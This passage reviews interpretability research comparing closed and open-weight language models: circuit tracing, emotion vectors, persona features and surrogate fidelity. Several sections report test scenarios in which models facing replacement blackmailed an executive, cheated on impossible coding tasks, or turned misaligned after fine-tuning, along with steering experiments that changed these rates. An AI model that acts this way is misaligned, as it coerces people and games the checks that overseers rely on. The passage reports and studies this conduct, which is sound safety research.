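Usama and Chang's argument relies partly on a general result from Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Such a network multiplies its input x by one matrix and then by another, so its output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

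(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The first layer can therefore transform its activations in any invertible way, as long as the second layer undoes the change. The output stays the same, but the similarities between inputs can change a lot. For example, suppose a layer has 64 independent activations of equal variance. If a second network multiplies one of them by ten and later divides it by ten, the two networks compute the same function, but the CKA between their layers is only 0.20.

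The reverse is also possible, because the later layers of two networks can read different parts of identical activations and so give different outputs.

Braun's team showed how much freedom this leaves by choosing weights that arranged a network's activations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output on the training data. They also arranged the activations of a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

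These networks show what is possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. Braun and colleagues proved that the freedom largely disappears if a linear network must also keep its error as low as possible when random noise disturbs its weights. How similarly the network represents different inputs then depends only on the training data. Requiring the network to perform well on new data or to resist noise in its inputs does not have this effect. Training methods that favour small weights may push networks towards the more constrained solutions, which fits Bali's finding that attention heads were more stable across seeds when the optimizer shrank the weights.

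How closely representation and function are related in real language models is therefore an empirical question. Usama and Chang write that their results show the separation to be "the norm", but they never identified the method that any model used to solve a problem. Their data show that CKA poorly predicts whether two models will both be right. The data do not show whether models that reach the same answer use the same reasoning.

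## Circuits traced in Claude and sought in open-weight models

Scores such as CKA measure how similarly two models represent their inputs, but not how either one reaches an answer. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, one prompt at a time. In 2025 Anthropic published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can't check them directly because its weights aren't public, but they can look for the same circuits in open-weight models.

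### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The researchers explain that answer in five steps:

1. **Replace the neurons.** As in the addition graphs, a transcoder imitates each neuron block using only a few active units. In a cross-layer transcoder, the units at one layer also help predict the outputs of later blocks. The prediction for layer l is ŷ(l) = Σ D(k, l) a(k), for k from 1 to l, where a(k) lists the activations of the units at layer k and D(k, l) holds the directions they write at layer l.
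2. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** Wherever the prediction differs from the block's true output, the researchers add the difference back as an error node. They also fix where each attention head attends, using the values from the real run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original model's output on this prompt.
3. **Compute influence.** The direct influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the weight connecting them. The influences on a unit add up to its total input. Suppose a unit that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from units for Texas, 1.5 from units that promote capital cities and 0.5 from error nodes. Texas then supplies 60% of its input.
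4. **Prune the graph.** The researchers remove units with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. They then label the remaining units and group similar ones by hand.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or boost a group of units in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is essential because the replacement may compute the answer differently from the model. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million units, of which about 235 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When Ameisen's team compared the influence of one unit on another with the effect of actually removing the first, the rank correlation was 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the effects were similar in the corrected copy and the original model, but the differences grew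 over further layers.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Haiku works partly in two steps when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this one. When the team suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

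The team found a more surprising circuit in rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" units changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating units for a chosen word at the line break made Haiku end the next line with that word 70% of the time.

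Haiku also uses many of the same units in different languages. The team asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and identified 27 units in the multilingual part of the circuit. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, though only ten were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. The team could change the language, the word or the operation (from antonym to synonym) separately. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so results from a small model may underestimate how much a large one shares.

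Other graphs covered addition, discussed earlier, and three behaviours of a chat assistant:

- **Diagnosis.** Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Haiku activated units for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt did not name, and these led it to suggest asking about visual disturbances.
- **Unknown names.** Units for "can't answer" are active by default and weaken when the model recognises a name. Activating the "known answer" units made Haiku invent a sport for a person it had no information about.
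- **Refusal.** Units for particular dangers feed into more general units for harmful requests, which promote a refusal. Lindsey's team suspect that post-training connects the two.

These circuits are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found units for planned words in only about half of the poems. The circuits therefore show what Haiku can do on certain prompts, but not how often it does so.

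### What open-weight models reproduced

Two months after the Haiku papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for circuit tracing. The library first supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and later added Qwen3 4B. EleutherAI released its own library, and Goodfire built a version for GPT-2. In their joint report with Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey and colleagues count more than 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia, a public website. They write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, but that small models' behaviours and mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's.

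The findings carried over less completely than the method did:

| Behaviour in Haiku | Open-weight models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the state, then its capital | Gemma 2 2B | same intermediate step |
| Separate units for concept and language | Gemma 2 2B | same separation, in a narrower test |
| Addition by parallel paths | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama | a different description, from a different method |
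| Choosing a rhyme and writing towards it | Qwen3, up to 14B | a simpler mechanism |
| Holding the rhyme at the line break | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | similar location |
| Diagnosis and refusal | none traced in comparable detail | unknown |

The evidence for the first two rows comes from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*. They found units for Texas in Gemma 2 2B and repeated the swap, multiplying the Texas units' activations by −4 and setting the California units to ten times their usual values. Before the swap, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 0.44. Afterwards, "Sacramento" was the most likely answer at 0.30, and "Austin" fell to 0.09. This is good evidence that a small open model uses the same intermediate step, although testing one pair of cities doesn't establish how generally it does so.

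In the language example, the team gave Gemma a Spanish sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph contained separate units for basketball and Spanish, and reversing the Spanish units made the model continue in English. This matches one part of the Haiku result. The team did not test whether the same circuit works in Chinese, or whether the operation can change independently of the language. Anthropic's announcement mentions that its researchers also studied multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Llama 3.2 1B, but gives no results.

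The assistant behaviours are largely untested. Hanna and colleagues noted in late 2025 that no one had used circuits to study refusal or jailbreaks systematically. The findings on unknown names have partial support from Ferrando and colleagues, who, as Lindsey's team point out, had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities that affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer.

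### Differences that come from the tool

Two graphs can differ even when the underlying circuits are the same, as Goodfire's work on GPT-2 shows within a single model. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 that handle prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years after the starting year and suppressing earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces the same behaviour with a cross-layer transcoder of 589,824 units.

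Goodfire found relevant units, but these did not work like the neurons in the earlier study. The most influential unit for the answer 18 promoted later years almost regardless of when the war began, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in 90. Another unit affected the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14. Goodfire chose its units from the graph for one prompt, in which the war began in 1711, whereas the earlier study combined many prompts. If the second graph had come from another model, a researcher might have concluded that the two models compare numbers differently.

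The type of transcoder also affects the length of the paths in a graph. Ameisen's team traced one prompt in the same model with a cross-layer transcoder and with separate transcoders for each layer. The average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. The per-layer graph included a chain of seven units for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into units in the first layer. Haiku's graphs use cross-layer transcoders, while the public transcoders for Qwen3 are per-layer, so a longer path in Qwen3 is not evidence of a more complicated circuit.

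Error nodes can also hide a circuit, because they have no inputs in the graph and researchers can't trace a path back through them. In one pair of graphs, error nodes supplied 39% of the influence on the answer with the cross-layer transcoder and 63% with the layer-by-layer transcoders. According to the joint report, error nodes are sometimes so prevalent that they block the important circuits. If a step is missing from an open-weight model's graph, the model may lack that step, or its transcoder may have failed to capture it.

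The original graphs also leave out why attention heads attend where they do. In Haiku's French circuit, the antonym units promote "large" partly by changing where heads attend, so the graph misses an important connection. Neuronpedia has since added a tool from OpenMOSS that includes attention. Until researchers apply the same tool of this kind to both models, comparing interventions that change the answer is safer than comparing the shapes of the graphs.

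### Planning and model size

Small models are useful stand-ins for large ones only if they have the mechanisms that matter in large ones. Planning is a good test case because researchers have looked for it in models of many sizes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning).

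The first test used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" should follow it. All the models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". When it was "an", only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80%, and the two smallest always chose "a".

The medium-sized models had part of the mechanism. In the 14-billion-parameter model, units for "accountant" activated units that promote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar units, but far fewer of them were active when the models failed. Multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random units did not help. A study of Qwen3 4B could therefore find a circuit that the model often fails to use.

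Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the units for the first line's rhyme sound and boosted those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the larger one. But the lines they wrote did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than their original lines did. The graphs suggest that this is because the model retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line when it is near the end of the second. Haiku, by contrast, had candidate rhyme words active at the line break and built the line towards them. The 14-billion-parameter model did have a few units that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

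In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the activations at a single token during generation. This changed the rhyme in every model family they tested. They also removed the first line and the last word of each couplet and had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that sound more likely. They conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

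The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. Maar's intervention on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but changing that word's activations is much like changing the word. The model can attend to that word when it produces the rhyme, without having planned the rhyme in advance. The line break is a stricter test of planning because it has no rhyme of its own, and intervening there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

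Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, confirmed this contrast in 14 models from three families. They copied activations from a prompt with a different rhyme into the original run, either at the last word or at the line break. The table shows how often the models produced the other rhyme after Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer. Each figure comes from five prompt pairs with 20 samples each.

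| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole residual stream at the best single layer. A probe could also read rhyme information at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, but replacing it barely changed what they wrote. Probing alone would have suggested that all three families use the same mechanism.

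Even Gemma 3 27B may differ from Haiku, which had units for particular words. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme sound as a success, so Gemma may represent only a rhyme sound at the line break.

Parameter count alone does not determine which models have the line-break mechanism. Within the Gemma 3 family, it appears only at the largest size, but Gemma 2 9B seems to have it and Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost eight times larger, does not. A researcher looking for a counterpart to Haiku's rhyme circuit would therefore have learned more from Gemma 2 9B than from the Llama model.

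## Emotion and persona directions in closed and open-weight models

Researchers can also look for a single direction that represents a concept wherever it comes up, which is much easier to repeat on another model than tracing a circuit. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of this kind on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and within months several groups had repeated parts of it on open-weight models. Most found the emotions arranged much as in Claude. Fewer tested whether the directions affect behaviour, and those tests gave mixed results.

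### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", and extracted a vector for each in four steps:

1. Ask Claude to write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels the emotion. For all the emotions together, this comes to 205,200 stories.
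2. Run Claude on each story and average the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion, and subtract the average over all emotions.
4. Remove the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these reflect something other than emotion.

Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels, although only the number changes.

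The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older psychological study, position along this direction correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second direction correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising. They expect that a simple text-embedding model applied to the same stories might produce a similar arrangement.

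Their main claim is that the vectors affect what Claude does. They tested this by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs. Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and they converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered with an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude were equally likely to choose either activity in a pair, a gain of 212 points for one would raise its chance of being chosen to 77%, and a loss of 303 would lower it to 15%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how strongly the vector's activity had tracked Claude's preferences before steering.

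Steering also changed how often Claude misbehaved. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes a test in which Claude learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. Moderate "anger" also increased blackmail, but with strong "anger" the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

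### The same arrangement in other models

The closest replication is *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), which applied the published procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. The table compares the results with those from Claude and from two smaller open models, each run on stories written by both smaller models.

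| Model | Leading axis and valence | Second axis and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | at most 0.21 with Apertus's stories, up to 0.45 with Gemma's |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | at most 0.21 with Apertus's stories, up to 0.45 with Gemma's |

The valence correlations are too close to rank the models. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma 2 27B runs from 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's figure. The figures for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B are also each model's highest across all its layers, whereas those for Claude and Gemma 2 27B come from one layer.

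The valence axis appears at different depths in different models. In Gemma-4-E4B it is strong in the early layers and collapses in the later ones, while in Apertus-8B it is absent early and emerges around the middle. Measuring only at the depth used for Claude could therefore underestimate how well Gemma-4-E4B represents valence. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports an axis from pleasant to unpleasant emotions in the larger Gemma 4 31B at all 11 depths tested, from 8% to 92% of the way through the model. That study identified the axis from the emotions at each end and did not compare it with human ratings.

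Arousal is less reliable. Hollowell obtained almost exactly Claude's figure but does not count it as a replication, because it depended on the layer and the number of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In Gemma 4 31B, the second axis separated stubborn and vindictive states from serene and nostalgic ones, which is not quite arousal. Gemini wrote the stories for that study, and this could explain the different axis, since the choice of author made such a difference in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

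### Twelve small models

Lan's team applied representational similarity analysis to SAE latents, and the method also works for emotion vectors. It correlates one model's table of similarities between emotions with another model's.

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, did this for 21 emotions, which make 210 pairs. The study covered the base and chat versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave every model the same short passages and took the activations at the last token of each passage.

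Five of the six chat models had similar arrangements: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations between them ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83, with the highest between the two Llama models. Post-training made little difference, since the base and chat versions of each of these models correlated at 0.92 or more.

Gemma-3 1B was the exception. Its chat version correlated with the other five at only 0.53 to 0.63, and its base version correlated at about 0.2 with every other model, including its own chat version. These low correlations probably reflect measurement problems more than Gemma's grasp of emotions. In the base version, even unrelated sentences produced activations pointing in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so small errors can dominate the comparison. The model also became numerically unstable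 from about layer 12 at the precision Jeong used.

Jeong's most important warning is that the high correlations between models come from applying one procedure to every model. In a separate test, Jeong used two versions of the procedure to extract vectors from text that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B generated themselves. The versions differed in eight details, including the number of samples, the layer, and the token at which to read the activations. Within the same model, vectors from the two versions correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral and 0.03 in Llama, far below the correlations between models from different companies when the procedure was the same.

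Jeong changed all eight details at once, so it is unclear which matter. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the numerical precision in one version, which matters because reducing precision from 16 to 8 bits, with everything else fixed, gave correlations of 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama. A low score between two published studies is therefore no evidence that their models differ. Hollowell's result is more informative because Hollowell followed Anthropic's procedure as closely as possible.

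### Whether human text explains the agreement

All these models learned from human writing, in which words for fear and panic appear in similar contexts. Any system that captures how people use words might arrange emotions in the same way, regardless of what it does with them. Jeong lists this as one of three explanations, along with the training objective and the overlap between companies' training data, and says the results cannot distinguish between them.

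Hollowell tested a simple version of the idea using only Gemma's token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same stories and built emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way.

| Measurement in Gemma 2 27B | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of leading axis with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second axis with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
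| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The pairwise similarities among all 171 emotions were also much the same at both stages, with a score of 0.88. Much of the arrangement is therefore present in the words of the stories before the model processes them. Two models given similar stories would probably share much of it even if their later layers had nothing in common.

Arousal needs more explanation because the layers have to build most of it, but it is also the part that recurs least reliably. The embedding test does not rule out human text as its source, because an average of single words would miss patterns that appear only across whole sentences and stories.

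Another of Hollowell's checks looks like evidence that the geometry governs how Gemma handles ordinary text, but it is weaker than it seems. On text from other sources, pairs of emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.91. Some of this follows from the arithmetic. The activity of a vector **v** on an activation **x** is the product **v** · **x**. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between the activity of **v** and that of another vector **w** would be

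(**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖)

which is exactly their cosine similarity. Real activations vary unequally, so the agreement did not have to be this close, but random vectors would also show some of it.

The vectors also may not represent emotions at all. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's method cannot distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually cause it. Stories about fear tend to contain danger, so the "afraid" vector might represent danger, and it would still respond to a Tylenol overdose. The paper also cites Anthropic's analysis of task preferences in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that analysis, the vectors active on preferred tasks tended to be for high-arousal emotions, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43, while the correlations with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. In Sonnet 4.5, vectors for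 pleasant emotions had tracked preferences. If the two analyses are comparable, the link between emotion vectors and preferences may differ even between Claude models.

Models with similar arrangements of emotions can behave differently. Jeong compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Llama 3.2 3B, whose emotion tables correlated at 0.81, close to the average for the five similar models. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen gave up its correct one in 80% of scenarios and Llama in 20%. Llama also followed formatting instructions better, scoring 0.85 to Qwen's 0.61. The comparison covers one pair of models and at most ten scenarios per measure. Neither behaviour obviously depends on emotion, so the two models could still use their emotion vectors in the same way. But the result does rule out predicting these behaviours from the arrangement of emotions.

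### Steering open-weight models

A shared mechanism would require the vectors to have similar effects as well as similar positions. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026) repeated Anthropic's preference experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with the same 171 emotions and number of stories. The table compares the two models, using "blissful" as the pleasant emotion for Claude and "content" for Llama.

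| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of pleasant vector with preference | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of "hostile" vector with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Change in Elo after adding pleasant vector | +212 | −4.6 |
| Change in Elo after adding "hostile" vector | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between steering effect and original correlation | 0.85 | −0.96 |

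The correlations without steering are nearly identical, but the effects of steering are reversed and tiny. Only 3 of the 35 vectors Hong tested moved preferences in the expected direction. A researcher who had only recorded activations would have concluded that the two models matched.

Hong attributes the reversal to safety training. When steered with a pleasant emotion, Llama rated helpful activities higher but unsafe ones much lower, so the average fell. Hong also points out that Llama's scores span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which would shrink any effect. But the change for the pleasant vector is 46 times smaller, so the narrower range explains only part of the difference.

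The reversal may come from how Hong built or applied the vectors rather than from a stable difference between Llama and Claude. Anthropic steered across several middle layers, while Hong steered at one. In Hong's earlier trial on the same Llama model, with 30 emotions and far fewer stories, all ten vectors tested moved preferences in the expected direction.

The study of Gemma 4 31B repeated the blackmail test, with 100 runs in each condition.

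| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "calm" | 82% |

The order matches Claude's, but the differences are small. If steering had no effect, a 9-point gap between the top and bottom rows would still arise about 6% of the time, and these are the two most different of the four conditions. The study also did not steer with random vectors as a control, which could change the rate just by disturbing the model. Gemma blackmailed so often without steering that the rate had little room to rise, so a scenario with a lower starting rate would be a better test.

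Other experiments found larger effects, but with different vectors or measures. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), increasing arousal made a model more sycophantic on three benchmarks, and decreasing it made the model less so. Increasing arousal also made Llama and Qwen3 models refuse fewer requests. These results are the best evidence that emotion directions can influence an open model's behavior. However, the researchers steered along general axes of valence and arousal, whereas Anthropic used vectors for particular emotions. They also classed 29 to 71% of outputs as out of distribution under the strongest arousal steering in the refusal tests, so damage to the model may explain some of the change in refusals.

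Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered model outputs between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know which texts had been steered all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. A change in tone is also a weaker result than a change in a model's decisions.

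*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) provides still weaker evidence from nine small models. All nine responded to steering in the expected direction, but the reported response was a rise in the target emotion's activity, and adding a vector to the activations raises activity along that vector almost by definition.

The effect of steering can also depend on the scenario. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected under its policy on AI-written text, describes tests in which Gemma 2 2B could cheat on an impossible programming task. In one scenario, steering towards "calm" and "confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 4%. In a second scenario, steering towards them lowered cheating from 46% to 8%, and steering away lowered it to zero. An AI judge labelled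 the 50 runs in each condition and agreed only moderately with a second judge, so the exact rates are uncertain. If the pattern is real, a vector's effect on one task does not reliably predict its effect on another, even within one model.

### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o and open models

Researchers have also compared closed and open models on directions that represent a type of character. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used SAEs to compare the model's activations before and after such fine-tuning, and found several latents for misaligned personas. A latent for a toxic persona had the most influence. Strengthening it made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening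 it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In ordinary text, this latent activated most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters.

Outsiders can fine-tune open models in the same way. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "Misaligned Persona" Features in Open-Weight Models*, used SAEs to search Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found latents that could steer the models towards misaligned behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, instead computed a direction as the difference between a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction also reduced misbehaviour in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data.

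The persona directions have causal evidence in both closed and open-weight models, which most of the emotion replications lack. But all of Soligo's models began as the same Qwen model and may have inherited the direction from it, so their agreement does not show that independently trained models converge. The match between GPT-4o and the open models rests on similar descriptions and similar steering effects, because no one has mapped one model's directions into another. The many villains in human writing could explain why all of these models represent villains, but not why changing that representation changes their answers. In this case, the models share some of the ways they use the concept, as well as the concept itself.

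## Open-weight models used to explain GPT and Gemini

Only OpenAI's researchers could search for persona latents inside GPT-4o. Outsiders can compare a closed model with an open one if the closed model's API returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, because researchers can use these to measure how much an answer depends on each part of a prompt. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues used such probabilities to test surrogates, the open-weight models that researchers study to make claims about a closed model.

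The models agreed fairly well on the answers to questions about short passages, but less well on which sentences the answers depended on. Part of that difference comes from how the team measured agreement. The models' attention patterns were the most similar, but they were almost useless for predicting whether a sentence supported or undermined an answer.

### What two probabilities reveal

When a transformer is about to answer, its computation ends in a vector z at the last token of the prompt. Every token t in the vocabulary has a fixed vector uₜ, and the model's score for t is z · uₜ. The model turns these scores into probabilities, whose logarithms are

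log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

The constant C depends on the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only the top few cannot calculate it. But C is the same for every token and cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities. For a true-or-false question, that difference is the log-odds:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u₊ − u₋) = z · v

Here u₊ and u₋ are the vectors for "true" and "false", and v is the direction that separates them. If a model gives "true" a probability of 85% and "false" 11.5%, its log-odds are 2. The outsider learns how far the model's final state lies along v, but not z or v themselves. Chlenski's team added up the probabilities of nine spellings of each label, such as "True" and "TRUE". This makes the formula an approximation but barely changes the results.

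To find out what an answer depends on, the team deleted one piece of the prompt and ran the model again. If the final state changes from z to z′, and Δz = z − z′, the effect of the deletion is

Δℓ = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′) = Δz · v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. This effect is the attribution of the deleted piece. It is positive if the piece favoured "true" and negative if it favoured "false". A deletion can move the state a long way and hardly affect the answer, as long as the movement is nearly perpendicular to v.

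Suppose two models both answer "true" with log-odds of 2. Deleting one sentence lowers the first model's log-odds to −1 and the second's to 1.8, so the sentence's attribution is 3 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The first model now answers "false", while the second still answers "true". Although both models originally gave the same answer, the second must have relied mainly on something other than the deleted sentence, perhaps another sentence or a fact it learned in training.

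Comparing how far the two states moved could miss this difference. If v has length 1 in both models and the deletion moved each state by 10 units, the values of cos θ are 0.3 and 0.02. The movements would be equal in size and differ only in direction.

### Four measures of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues define four kinds of agreement between a surrogate S and a target T. Each is a squared Pearson correlation, r², over many prompts or deletions, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the table, m is an internal quantity: the attention a segment receives, the size ‖Δz‖ of the movement, or its alignment cos θ.

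| Fidelity | What it compares | Formula | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | log-odds of the answers | r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T) | log-probabilities of both |
| Attribution | effects of deletions | r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T) | log-probabilities of both |
| Mechanistic | an internal quantity in each model | r²(m_S, m_T) | internals of both |
| Cross-level | the surrogate's internal quantity and the target's attributions | r²(m_S, Δℓ_T) | internals of the surrogate, log-probabilities of the target |

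r² was chosen because it would be 1 if a single linear map turned the surrogate's final states into the target's and also matched up their answer directions. The two models' log-odds would then be proportional, and so would their attributions. A low r² therefore rules out this relationship but not looser similarity.

A single sentence cannot show that fidelity is low, because r² ignores scale. If the second model's attributions were always a fifteenth of the first's, as in the example, the pair would score 1. r² also ignores sign, so two models with exactly opposite attributions would score 1 as well.

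The team tested eleven chat models from four families. They ran Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, with full access to the internals. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models through APIs. The team counted these three Llamas as closed although their weights are public, so only half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs have a GPT or Gemini model as the target.

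The main benchmark was BoolQ, which has 3,270 true-or-false questions about Wikipedia passages. The other three were WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fits a sentence), ANLI (deciding whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (multiple-choice questions about a text). On BoolQ, the team deleted every sentence in turn, including the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions. They also deleted 10,000 randomly sampled words, one at a time.

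### Agreement on answers and on reasons

The table gives the median over all pairs of models for prediction and attribution, and over pairs of open models for attention. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their scores use a many-answer version of r² that is equivalent to linear CKA, and are not directly comparable with those in the other rows.

| Benchmark | Prediction | Attribution | Average attention |
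|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, by sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.904 |
| BoolQ, by word | 0.719 | 0.168 | 0.801 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 | 0.852 |
| ANLI, three rounds | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 | 0.948 to 0.950 |
| RACE | 0.791 | 0.334 | 0.905 |

For pairs of an open surrogate and a model accessible only through an interface, the BoolQ figures were somewhat lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for sentence-level attribution. Attribution agreement was only slightly higher for models from the same developer (0.489) than for models from different developers (0.439).

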